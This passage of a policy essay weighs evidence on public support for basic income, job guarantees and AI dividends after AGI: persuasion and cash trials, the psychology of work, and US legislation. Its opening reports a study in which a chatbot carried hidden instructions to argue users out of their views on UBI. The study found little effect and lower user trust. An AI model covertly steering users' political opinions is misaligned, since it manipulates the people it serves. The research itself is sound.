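A short article is a weak form of persuasion. An AI chatbot can answer each person's objections and keep going for weeks, and some AI companies have an interest in making basic income popular. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a chatbot could change people's political views. The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for everyday tasks for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for the next eight weeks, in August and September 2026.

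One group used an ordinary chatbot. A second used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then, during the final survey, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
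| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

The hidden persuasion had no detectable effect on the vote. Four in ten participants had no conversation that mentioned UBI, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to encourage such conversations. Those who did hear the argument changed their views little more, perhaps because a passing remark in a chat about household budgets is easy to ignore. Participants also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

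The open conversation had a much larger effect, but Velez and colleagues measured it straight afterwards. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot improved people's views of social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect was 0.101. If the effect on views of UBI faded at the same rate, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.22. The people in the conversation group were also taking part in a paid survey, whereas most voters would not sit through a conversation about welfare policy with a machine that disagreed with them.

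The open conversation moved people who had opposed UBI 0.22 standard deviations towards it, and people who had supported it 0.42 away from it. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs confirming. If it holds, it should worry supporters of UBI, because average support would fall by 0.10 standard deviations in an evenly split electorate where everyone heard a good case against their own view.

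### How far opinion can move

The experiments used different scales, so their effects can be compared only roughly, as a percentage of each scale. In Finland, adding the job-search condition moved ratings by less than 2%. Making the rich pay for a scheme that helped only the needy moved them by 9%. The open conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 12%, and the hidden campaign moved them by about 1%. A determined argument can therefore change attitudes as much as a well-chosen design can, but only among people who agree to listen, and opponents can also make their case.

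Changes to a scheme's design have the advantage of staying in place whether or not anyone is paying attention, but most of the popular ones make the scheme less like a UBI. A payment for people in need, who must look for work if they can, is ordinary social assistance with a larger source of funding. Funding is the main exception, since taxing companies and capital raised support for universal payments without changing who received them.

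Under the most popular work condition, people qualified if they were looking for work or unable to work. After AGI, officials could stretch "unable to work" to cover almost everyone, much as they could with Marx's common fund. A government could then keep the rule voters like and still pay most of the population, provided voters accepted that a healthy person whom no employer needs counts as unable to work.

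There is some evidence that people closer to losing their jobs would accept payments without conditions. In the Spanish experiment, respondents at high risk in the labour market preferred these to payments that required people to look for work or prove they could not, though they still wanted a means test. Rincón García calls their preference for unconditional payments "very striking" because they stood to gain most from the conditional version.

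## Do people need work, or only the income?

Just over half of Americans, and of participants in the 64-country dialogue, chose guaranteed jobs over guaranteed income. They may have misjudged what a job does for them. Someone who has always worked can only guess at life without a job, and may fear poverty more than idleness. Of the three beliefs behind "work as dignity", the belief that a job benefits the worker is the easiest to test, because it is a claim about how people fare.

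### What people would accept for leaving

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, October 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs sorted those with jobs into four profiles by what they valued most about their work.

| Profile | Share of workers | What they chiefly value |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | About 33% | Purpose, learning, contributing to society |
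| Transactional | 26% | Pay and benefits |
| Community | 23% | Belonging and company |
| Status-driven | 17% | Recognition and prestige |

Low earners were about as likely as high earners to value work for reasons other than pay, and blue-collar workers about as likely as white-collar ones. That counts against the view that only professionals find meaning in their jobs.

Jacobs then asked how large a guaranteed income people would need before leaving their jobs, in steps of ten percentage points up to 120% of current pay. Most would leave for an income equal to their salary. One in five would stay even at 120%, giving up an extra fifth of their salary to keep working. This share was similar across income groups, at 21% among low earners, 18% among middle earners and 22% among high earners.

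The two profiles differed less than their names suggest. The typical Transactional worker would leave for 70% of current pay, and the typical Intrinsic worker for 80%. When Jacobs compared people with similar incomes, occupations and backgrounds, the gap shrank to about two points. It was five to six points when he allowed for the nearly one in four Intrinsic workers who refused every offer.

These answers partly support Korinek and Juelfs's inference that a payment smaller than the wage would fully compensate most workers. 81% of Jacobs's respondents were satisfied with their jobs, but most would leave them. The inference does not hold for the fifth who would refuse 120%, and a government could not identify those people by income or occupation.

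*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by researchers at Google DeepMind (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), reports that 85% to 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Many Swedish winners used the money to take unpaid leave or shorten their hours.

A winner who keeps working gets both the wage and the prize, whereas Jacobs's respondents had to choose between their salary and the guaranteed income. A UBI would work like the prize while jobs are plentiful. After AGI, when a human job might pay next to nothing, the choice would look more like the one Jacobs offered, and more people would probably stop working. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which develops AI and supported his survey. However, both papers conclude that a basic income might not make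 up for lost work, a result that doesn't help a company sell automation.

### Three trials of cash

Answers to a hypothetical offer are only predictions, but researchers in the United States, Germany and Finland have observed what people do when they receive real payments. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the American trial. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the trial's almost $40 million in payments, and the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* traces the project to Sam Altman's belief that AI may make some form of basic income necessary. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on the German trial, which private donors funded. Finland's government ran a trial in 2017 and 2018.

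| | United States | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 people on low incomes | 122 people aged 21 to 40, living alone and in work | 2,000 unemployed people |
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years | €1,200 a month for three years | €560 a month for two years |
| Comparison group | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | 1,580 people who got no payment | Unemployed people on ordinary benefits |
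| Effect on work | Income from other sources fell by about $2,000 a year | None on employment | No significant effect |
| Effect on well-being | Higher in the first year, then no different | Better mental health and life satisfaction | Higher life satisfaction |

The American recipients gave up about one dollar of other income for every six they received. Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that they replaced the lost work with other productive activity, which counts against the hope that a basic income would free people for care, study and volunteering. After the first year, the recipients' well-being was no better than the comparison group's, even though the payments continued.

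The German recipients fared better. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) found in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* that recipients gave nearly 8% of the money to charity, family or friends. They also slept better and spent more time with friends. According to FRIBIS, a basic-income research institute at the University of Freiburg, recipients and the comparison group both worked about 40 hours a week, but recipients changed jobs and took training more often. WU Vienna reports that before the trial, the public and academic experts substantially overestimated how much recipients would cut their work.

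But the German recipients had jobs as well as the payment, so their gains are weak evidence of how people would fare on the payment alone. They were also fairly young and knew the money would stop after three years, which made it risky to give up a career. Bohmann and colleagues think cash improves mental health when it gives people the power to change their lives. In an interview for UBIE's *Debunking the social hammock myth*, their co-author Jürgen Schupp points to the size of the payment, which raised recipients' household income by 46% to 110%.

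Finland's trial comes closest to testing life without a job, since everyone in it was unemployed at the start. The payment was roughly equal to basic unemployment benefit, so the main change was that recipients no longer had to look for work to get it and could keep it if they found some. In a survey at the end, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group. But only about 30% of recipients and about 20% of the comparison group replied, and satisfied people may have been more likely to reply.

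### The same pay, with and without a job

None of the cash trials included a group that earned the same money by working. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran an experiment that did. It took place in the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal employment. The researchers assigned 745 adults at random, by block of the camp, to one of three groups for eight weeks:

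- One group got 50 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey.
- Another got 450 taka, about $5.30, for answering the same survey.
- The third got an average of 450 taka for about three days' work a week. Four times a day they recorded what fifteen of their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in total.

The researchers combined measures such as depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth into an index. Compared with the first group, work raised the index by 0.21 units. The larger cash payment raised it by 0.06, which could be chance. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, whereas a year-long counselling programme for refugees in the Bangladesh camps had reduced it by 0.15. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where an improvement is hard to fake to please an employer.

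When the eight weeks ended, the researchers offered the workers another week. About 70% were willing to do it for nothing, and about 55% would do it unpaid even if they could instead earn $2.50 by answering a short survey. Hussam and colleagues give 66% in their abstract, but by either count most of these very poor people preferred a week of unpaid work to being paid for a survey.

A second experiment took place in the Austrian village of Marienthal, the subject of a famous 1933 study by Marie Jahoda and her colleagues after its only factory closed and most residents lost their jobs. In 2020 the public employment service offered a job to everyone in the municipality who had been unemployed for nine months or more. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the 62 people who were eligible at the start into pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to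 begin four months before the other. Early in 2021 they compared the early starters with those still waiting.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the early starters' well-being was 0.73, against 0.58 for those waiting, and their sense of social recognition was 0.75 against 0.62. Symptoms of anxiety and depression barely differed. A year later, participants were still doing much better than similar unemployed people in nearby towns. They could refuse a job without losing benefits, yet everyone who got an offer after the preparatory training accepted it.

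Only about 40 people answered the survey behind the first comparison. The jobs also paid more than benefits, raising monthly income by 44%, from €888 to €1,280, so the Austrian results cannot separate the effect of work from the effect of the extra money. The camp experiment can separate them, but it lasted only eight weeks, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying its results to other places and kinds of work.

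### Money, routine and shame

Jahoda argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. The psychologist David Fryer replied that unemployment hurts mainly because people without money cannot plan their lives. Chan and colleagues find support for both. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain was the strongest predictor of their mental state, but status, time structure and purpose also mattered.

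Lost income is part of the reason that losing a job harms people. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which factory closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets and different attitudes to work. More generous unemployment benefits in some American states also reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk. But money does not explain all of the harm. Even in Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, workers who lost their jobs in a closure were 79% more likely to die in that year than they otherwise would have been, and still 11% more likely 20 years later.

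The evidence that people miss the routine and company of work is weaker than one might expect. Across Europe, unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and some see more. Hussam and colleagues gave some workers in the refugee camp a calendar showing their working days in advance, but this made no difference to their well-being. Refugees who had been more idle beforehand gained no more from the job than others. In Marienthal, the early starters reported slightly more structure and social interaction, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

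Work may still keep people mentally active. Early retirement causes a measurable loss of cognitive ability, according to studies that compare countries with different retirement rules. But it may not take much to replace some of what a job provides, at least for older people, whose well-being and health improve with as little as one or two hours of volunteering a week.

The harm from breaking a norm is easiest to see when people's status changes and little else does. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed unemployed Germans who reached retirement age. Chan and colleagues report that these people's life satisfaction rose significantly when they became pensioners, although their income and daily routine stayed essentially the same. A wider European study found a 23% fall in depression when people reached the age for early retirement.

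The retired Germans may have felt better because nobody expected them to have a job any more. But a pension also brings certainty and ends what may have been years of failed applications, and either could make someone happier even if other people saw them no differently. The Finnish result is ambiguous in the same way, because recipients were free of both the stigma of a conditional benefit and the tedium of meeting its conditions.

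Comparisons between places help to isolate the effect of the social norm that people should work. In "The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being" (2004), Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured local attitudes by how Swiss communities voted in a 1997 referendum on cutting unemployment benefits. Where more voters had backed the cuts, unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives and found new jobs faster. Chan and colleagues cite a British study in which unemployment hurt less when a person's partner, household or region also had more people out of work. Together with the finding that unemployment hurts more in historically Protestant societies, these results are fairly strong evidence that other people's expectations cause part of the harm.

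The camp experiment suggests that those expectations can come from the family. Hussam and colleagues asked people to rank themselves against the most valued member of their family. Men ranked themselves higher when they had the job and, if anything, lower when they got only the cash. Women ranked themselves higher with either. After the researchers accounted for standing in the family, the job had little effect on people's standing in the wider community.

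If shame causes much of the harm, a government could reduce it cheaply by treating displaced workers as retired, giving them a pension instead of unemployment benefit and no longer asking them to look for jobs. Two findings suggest this would help only some of them. People tend to see retirement as a reward for a long working life, which a 25-year-old has not had. The 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced out also fare much worse than those who chose to go. AGI would force most people out, but workers who took a generous offer to leave, as most of Jacobs's respondents would, might feel that they had chosen to.

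### A rich society where few people work

In the Austrian, German, Finnish and American studies, most adults around the participants had jobs. If stigma fades as joblessness spreads, as the British study suggests, these studies overstate how much people would suffer after AGI. They could also understate it, because someone living on a payment today can still go back to work, and many of their friends, shops and clubs depend on people with wages.

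The camp and Marienthal in the 1930s are exceptions, because few people in either place had regular work. Jahoda's team still described devastating effects on the village. In the camp, 78% of participants had symptoms of depression at the start, and a job still helped them though most of their neighbours had none. But both communities were desperately poor, and the refugees had fled mass killing only two years earlier. Both had also lost their work recently, so their old expectations may not have had time to fade. No study covers a prosperous society where most people have not worked for a generation.

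### Would jobs with little output confer dignity?

Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, argues that full employment should be the goal if AI destroys jobs. Sperling, a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, complains that UBI's promoters in Silicon Valley treated permanently higher joblessness as something to cope with rather than prevent. After AGI, full employment would require governments to create millions of jobs that machines could do better, and it is uncertain whether these jobs would benefit the people who held them.

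Workers often see value in jobs that outsiders dismiss, which is one reason for optimism. Hussam and colleagues cite research in which 94% of people in jobs that sociologists considered useless or alienating found their work meaningful. The refugees' job was only to tally their neighbours' activities, and its main benefit seems to have been better standing in the family, which may depend more on earning a wage than on what the work produces. In Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private ones, despite lighter workloads. Chan and colleagues caution that public jobs in the Gulf states also pay unusually well, so the happiness may have little to do with the work.

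However, none of these experiments tested a job that its holder knew to be pointless. The researchers told the refugees that aid organisations needed the information to improve services. The organisers in Marienthal made a particular effort to create useful work, such as repairing furniture, helping elderly residents and refurbishing the local museum. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men during the Depression, lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%, but its conservation projects were also clearly useful.

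The closest thing to a sham job in these studies was the larger payment for a five-minute survey in the camp. Hussam and colleagues deliberately presented the money as earned so that people wouldn't feel they were taking a handout. It did little for most measures of well-being and, if anything, lowered men's opinion of themselves. Adding a token task to a payment is therefore unlikely to give people the benefits of earning a wage.

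Guaranteed jobs would probably need to involve real effort and be plausibly useful to other people. Digging holes and filling them in would not qualify, but many jobs that a machine could also do would, such as keeping an elderly neighbour company or looking after a public garden. Such jobs are hard to create in large numbers. The Marienthal programme had a budget of €7.4 million for 112 eligible people over three and a half years, or about €66,000 each before any savings on benefits. Its staff fitted jobs to each person's health, interests and family obligations, and a government facing mass displacement would have to do the same for millions of people.

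## Which plans could pass in the United States?

For thirty years Congress has increasingly tied help for poor adults to work. A plan to share income after AGI, whether through guaranteed jobs or a universal payment, would have to replace or fit around laws written for an economy where people could find jobs.

### Work tests since 1996

Until 1996, poor families with children had a legal right to cash through Aid to Families with Dependent Children. A Republican Congress and President Clinton, who had promised to "end welfare as we know it", replaced it with grants to the states. States had to get a set share of recipients into work or training, and could not use federal money to support most families for more than five years. Congress fixed the grants at roughly what it had been spending before, so a wish to save money does not explain this part of the reform well. House Democrats split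 98 to 98 on the final bill, so the work test also had support beyond the right. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, calculates that cash aid reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children in 1996 and 21 in 2020.

Congress relaxed the principle when the pandemic closed workplaces. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96–0 for a law that sent most adults $1,200, including those with no earnings. It also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which left many low-paid workers better off without a job. A Republican amendment to cap the benefits at a worker's previous wage failed on a tied vote. In the summer of 2021 about half the states, nearly all with Republican governors, ended a smaller supplement early to get people back to work. People who lose their jobs to AGI would be as blameless as those laid off in 2020, but the 2020 aid lasted little more than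 a year, and people expected those jobs to return.

In March 2021 Democrats turned the child tax credit into something close to a child allowance for one year. They raised it from $2,000 to $3,600 for a child under six and $3,000 for an older one, and paid the full amount to parents with no earnings, who had previously received little or nothing. Half of it arrived in monthly instalments between July and December. Child poverty, by the Census Bureau's broader measure, fell to 5.2% that year, partly because of other pandemic payments, and rose to 12.4% in 2022.

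Extending the 2021 expansion of the child tax credit required the votes of all 50 Democratic senators, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused. He had asked for a work requirement but also objected to the cost and to inflation, so it is unclear which objection was decisive. Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and colleagues predicted in 2021 that a permanent expansion would lead about 1.5 million parents to stop working, while studies of the six monthly payments found no clear fall in employment. Both could be right, because few parents would give up a job for payments that might end that December. In 2025 Congress raised the credit to $2,200 and kept the rule that denies the full amount to parents with little or no earnings.

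The tax and spending law of 2025 also brought work tests to Medicaid, for the roughly 20 million adults aged 19 to 64 who are insured through the expansion that most states adopted. According to *Medicaid's work rule is due January 1* (Salcedo, 2026), they will have to spend 80 hours a month on work, volunteering or a work programme, study at least half time, or earn $580 a month. Parents of children aged 13 or under are exempt, as are pregnant, disabled and medically frail people. This is workfare, but the activities that count resemble those of a participation income. An adult with no prospect of a job could keep their insurance by volunteering for about 18 hours a week.

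As of early December 2026, it is uncertain when anyone will lose coverage under Medicaid's work requirement. The rule takes effect in 43 states and Washington, D.C., on 1 January 2027, but the federal agency in charge of Medicaid has offered to let states wait until July before removing anyone for breaking it (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). Iowa declined the offer. Another 19 states and the capital have asked for a longer delay, which could last until the end of 2028, and four states are suing to be exempt from the rule. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes, but President Trump could veto a repeal.

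One of the lawsuits concerns the meaning of "unable to work", which officials might stretch to cover most people after AGI. The Medicaid agency wanted medically frail people to show that their condition significantly limited their ability to meet the requirement. On 29 October a federal judge struck down that extra test. An administration opposed to paying jobless people could narrow the definition again, and claimants would then depend on the courts.

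People who meet the rules can still lose benefits because of paperwork. Arkansas tried a similar Medicaid requirement in 2018, and Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) found that it reduced insurance coverage without raising employment. More than 95% of the people the requirement targeted already met it or should have been exempt. The 2025 law also widened the work test for SNAP, the federal food aid programme, and participation fell from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026. Arizona lost about half its participants, and state officials blamed their own trouble applying the new rules.

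By 2024, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota had gone further and banned guaranteed-income programmes, which pay selected residents a monthly sum without conditions. Such bills typically define the banned payments as "unearned" and exempt programmes that require work or training, which puts the beliefs about desert and reciprocity into law. In Texas, the attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued to stop Harris County from paying about 1,900 poor households $500 a month, and the state's supreme court blocked the scheme in 2024.

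### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has voted Republican in every presidential election since 1968, yet it pays cash to nearly every resident each year with no work requirement. Its largest oil field lies under state land, and a 1976 constitutional amendment puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. Each year the legislature can draw about 5% of the fund's average value, which it divides between the dividend and the state budget. Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay can claim the dividend, including children. The dividend was $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

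Jay Hammond, the Republican governor who championed Alaska's dividend, described it as the owners' share of a common resource. He also expected people who received a cheque to stop politicians from raiding the fund. The first version paid $50 for each year a person had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959, which rewarded something like a contribution. The US Supreme Court struck that down in 1982, and the state has paid everyone equally since. In 1999, as Hammond had expected, voters protected the fund, with 83% rejecting a proposal to use some of its earnings to balance the state budget.

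In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether Alaska's dividend makes people work less. Every Alaskan gets the money, so they compared the state with a weighted average of other states that had matched its employment before 1982. After that date, the share of people in work was about the same in both, but part-time work was 1.8 percentage points higher in Alaska. Jones and Marinescu think some people did cut back, while the spending of the dividends created jobs for others, mostly in local services. Spending creates those jobs only if employers hire people, so the result would not carry over to an economy run by AGI.

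Alaska's dividend may escape the objection to unearned money because the wealth behind it is commonly owned, or only because the payments are too small to live on. Size alone cannot be the reason. A family of four received $13,136 in 2022 and $4,000 in 2025, while the 2021 child tax credit gave at most $7,200 to a family with two young children. The payments were similar in size, but a work test became an issue only for the tax credit. The two programs differed in who paid, since Alaska has had no state income tax since 1980, and in who received the money. When everyone gets the same cheque, voters cannot point to a group of idle recipients.

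Common ownership of a resource does not guarantee a dividend. Texas and Wyoming also hold large public funds built on mineral wealth, but they spend the earnings on schools and state budgets. Common ownership made Alaska's dividend easy to defend, but residents' habit of receiving it has probably done more to preserve it. Even so, since 2016 Alaska's governors and legislators have paid less than the old statutory formula would give, and the state's highest court has allowed it.

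No one has tested a dividend large enough to live on, in Alaska or anywhere else. The three-year American cash trial paid $12,000 a year and reduced work, so a bigger dividend might revive the complaint about idleness. Alaskans seem to keep that complaint separate from their dividend. Their state is one of the 43 where the Medicaid work rule is due to apply, so a resident who doesn't work could receive the dividend but lose health insurance.

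### Public stakes in AI companies

OpenAI published a set of policy ideas on 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). Its main proposal on income is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake, "including those not invested in financial markets" (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI's page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The Financial Times reported that Altman had privately made a more specific suggestion, that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to a national fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

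On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a one-time tax that AI companies would pay by handing over half their stock. It would apply to firms with more than $200 million in annual AI sales (Roll Call, 2026). The fund is expected to hold $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 per person, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block company decisions.

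In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders relies on the argument from shared human knowledge, which participants in the 64-country dialogue liked best. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* quotes Altman in support of that argument.

Sanders needs a stronger case for common ownership than Alaska did. Alaska already owned its oil and only had to decide how to use the revenue, whereas Sanders would first have to take the shares from their present owners. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out that these owners include retirement savers. It also notes that the bill forbids the fund to sell its shares but doesn't explain how the fund would pay out 5% a year. Most large technology companies pay their shareholders far less than that.

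The fund's payments would also be small next to lost wages. To pay everyone $1,000 a month instead of $1,000 a year, the fund would have to be about twelve times as large, or $84 trillion. Altman's 5%, applied to the same companies, would pay each person about $100 a year. Sanders's office expects the payments to grow with the companies, and they would if AGI moved most income to the companies' owners. The office also claims that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. This is only partly true, because a fund that held half the shares would take half of any fall in their value.

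The plan polls well despite these gaps. TechRadar's *‘The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors’* (2026) reports a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults in which 69% supported moving half of AI companies' stock into a national fund. Support was only five points lower, at 64%, when the question named Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist.

Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for the House in New York, proposed a different kind of AI dividend on 20 April 2026. It would pay nothing until AI displaced workers on a large scale. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes a memo in which he called it "an insurance policy". He would fund it with a tax on AI use, public equity in leading AI firms and changes to tax breaks that reward replacing workers. Some of the money would go to training and AI oversight. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving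 Fast* lists the triggers: a sustained fall in labour force participation, falling pay in affected sectors, or fast AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth.

With prime-age employment steady in November 2026, the participation trigger would not yet have started payments. The delay suits public opinion because payments would begin only once bad luck was the obvious explanation for joblessness. But lobbyists would fight over how to measure "AI-driven" growth, and households could wait a long time for help.

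James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, campaigned on an AI dividend in a state where many landowners get cheques for their oil. He told a crowd in Arlington, "we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). In November he beat Paxton, the attorney general who had sued Harris County over its cash payments, and became the first Democrat to win a Texas Senate seat since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). His platform also included a higher minimum wage and universal child care, and 2026 was a good year for Democrats, so his win is weak evidence of support for the dividend itself. It does show that a candidate can campaign on one in Texas and win.

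Two of the AI industry's best-known figures have backed payments to everyone. According to The New Republic, Sam Altman wrote in 2016 that he was "fairly confident" some version of basic income would arrive nationally. He has since floated a "Universal Basic Compute" that would give people a share of AI's output. Elon Musk called for a "Universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque. Their support may not help, since Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires’ UBI support* (2026) reports that left-wing members of the House doubt their sincerity.

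### Republicans and the word "dividend"

Republican leaders treat basic income and dividends very differently. In June 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of people living on government payments as a left-wing "fantasy" that amounted to "everyone on welfare". After the Democrats won Congress in November 2026, *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (Bandoch and Corinth, 2026) urged them to reject basic income, arguing that it would cost trillions, revive inflation and weaken the incentive to work.

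Trump has been more open to public ownership. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that on 5 June 2026 he told reporters "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the AI companies. Officials had discussed having companies hand over shares voluntarily and sending the returns to every household, an idea Altman first put to Trump in early 2025. Trump's government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for a public stake in AI firms.

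In September Trump promised $5,000 to every adult if Republicans kept both houses of Congress. He called the money a "dividend" and a "reward" for having lived through the Biden years (ABC News, *Trump defends proposed $5,000 dividend as 'reward'*, 2026). The payment had no work requirement. Several Republicans opposed the plan (Goddard, *Trump $5,000 'Dividend' Check Faces Pushback*, 2026), and the critics ranged from a centrist to a member of the conservative Freedom Caucus (Touchberry, *'Trump dividend' checks meet mounting GOP resistance*, 2026). Representative Thomas Massie complained of inflation and vote-buying, and others asked where an estimated $1.3 trillion would come from. The critics complained mainly about money and motive and said little about idleness. Republicans lost Congress, so the condition was not met.

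Sacks admitted that the Sanders fund appealed even to conservatives, but warned that a government that owned and controlled AI could use it for surveillance and censorship. This objection, too, was not about work. A fund that held non-voting shares would meet much of it, but would also remove the power over companies that Sanders values as much as the money.

### Guaranteed jobs and insured wages

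Job guarantees poll better than any cash scheme but have a poor record in Congress. Early drafts of the Humphrey–Hawkins bill in the 1970s would have given people an enforceable right to a job, but the version that became law in 1978 only set targets for unemployment. In 2018, Senator Cory Booker proposed a three-year pilot in up to 15 areas, but the bill never came to a vote.

The cost of a national job guarantee is a serious obstacle. Mark Paul, William Darity and Darrick Hamilton (2018) estimated that it would employ the equivalent of 9.7 million full-time workers at $543 billion a year, or about $56,000 each. TechRadar cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that up to 15 million Americans could lose their jobs during a ten-year transition to AI. If all of them needed a guaranteed job at once, the program would cost about $840 billion a year. AGI could displace many more workers than that.

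Wage insurance is cheaper and has already been law. A federal programme for workers aged 50 or over who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) found that it helped people return to work sooner and probably paid for itself. Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022, more because of a dispute over trade policy than any objection to the payments. The idea remains popular, with 80% of Americans in the *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026) wanting the government to start preparing transition programmes immediately. Kornbluh and Rodney, whose organisations ran the poll, conclude that workers want help through the transition, "not a check to sit it out".

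### How much of the resistance is about work?

The work norm explains some of these defeats better than others. Paying about 260 million adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.1 trillion a year, roughly three-fifths of what the federal government collects. Congress would struggle to pass that even if nobody objected to paying people who don't work. The norm matters more for aid to poor adults. In 1996 Congress imposed work tests without cutting the cash grants, and Republicans fought over the size of unemployment benefits even during a lockdown.

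Opposition to welfare is also tied to race. In *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Martin Gilens found that white Americans who thought Black people were lazy were much more likely to oppose welfare. Joe Soss and colleagues (2001) showed that after the 1996 reform, states with more Black recipients tended to adopt stricter rules. A duty to work that applied equally to everyone should not produce that pattern. But the stereotype is that Black people break this duty, so researchers can't fully separate racial prejudice from belief in the duty. The stereotype is less likely to turn voters against a payment to every citizen than against a benefit for the poor.

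Senate rules favour plans that save money. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Bills passed under a special budget procedure need only a simple majority, but they can't include provisions that have little effect on the budget or that add to deficits in the long run. Democrats used this procedure to pass the 2021 child credit for one year, and Republicans used it to pass the Medicaid work rule, which cuts spending by about $300 billion over a decade and has no end date. A tax on AI stock could probably pass this way, but the commission's power over companies probably could not.

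The AI industry uses its money to oppose some plans and promote weaker ones. Political committees with funding from AI billionaires spent heavily to defeat Bores, while OpenAI's chief executive was offering the government a stake, which would cost the companies far less than Sanders's tax.

Distrust of government can help or hurt a dividend. Hammond argued for sending Alaskans cheques partly because he trusted them more than the legislature to guard the fund. The same distrust weakens the case for a job guarantee, because officials would have to create and supervise millions of jobs.

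### From most to least feasible

The table ranks the schemes by how likely Congress is to adopt and keep a national version before 2029, when Trump's term ends. Until then a bill needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

| Rank | Scheme | Nearest American precedent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workfare | Already law for cash aid, food aid and Medicaid | Administration, and after AGI a lack of jobs |
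| 2 | Wage insurance | Trade programme, closed to new applicants since 2022 | Little urgency in Congress |
| 3 | Small capital dividend | Alaska, since 1982 | Getting hold of the shares |
| 4 | More free public services | Medicaid expansion | Taxes; Congress cut Medicaid in 2025 |
| 5 | Job guarantee | Depression-era public works | Cost, administration and 60 Senate votes |
| 6 | Participation income | The activities that count for Medicaid | No organised supporters |
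| 7 | Shorter working week | The 40-hour week, from 1938 | Employers and 60 Senate votes |
| 8 | UBI large enough to live on | Pandemic cheques, which were far smaller | Taxes and the work norm together |

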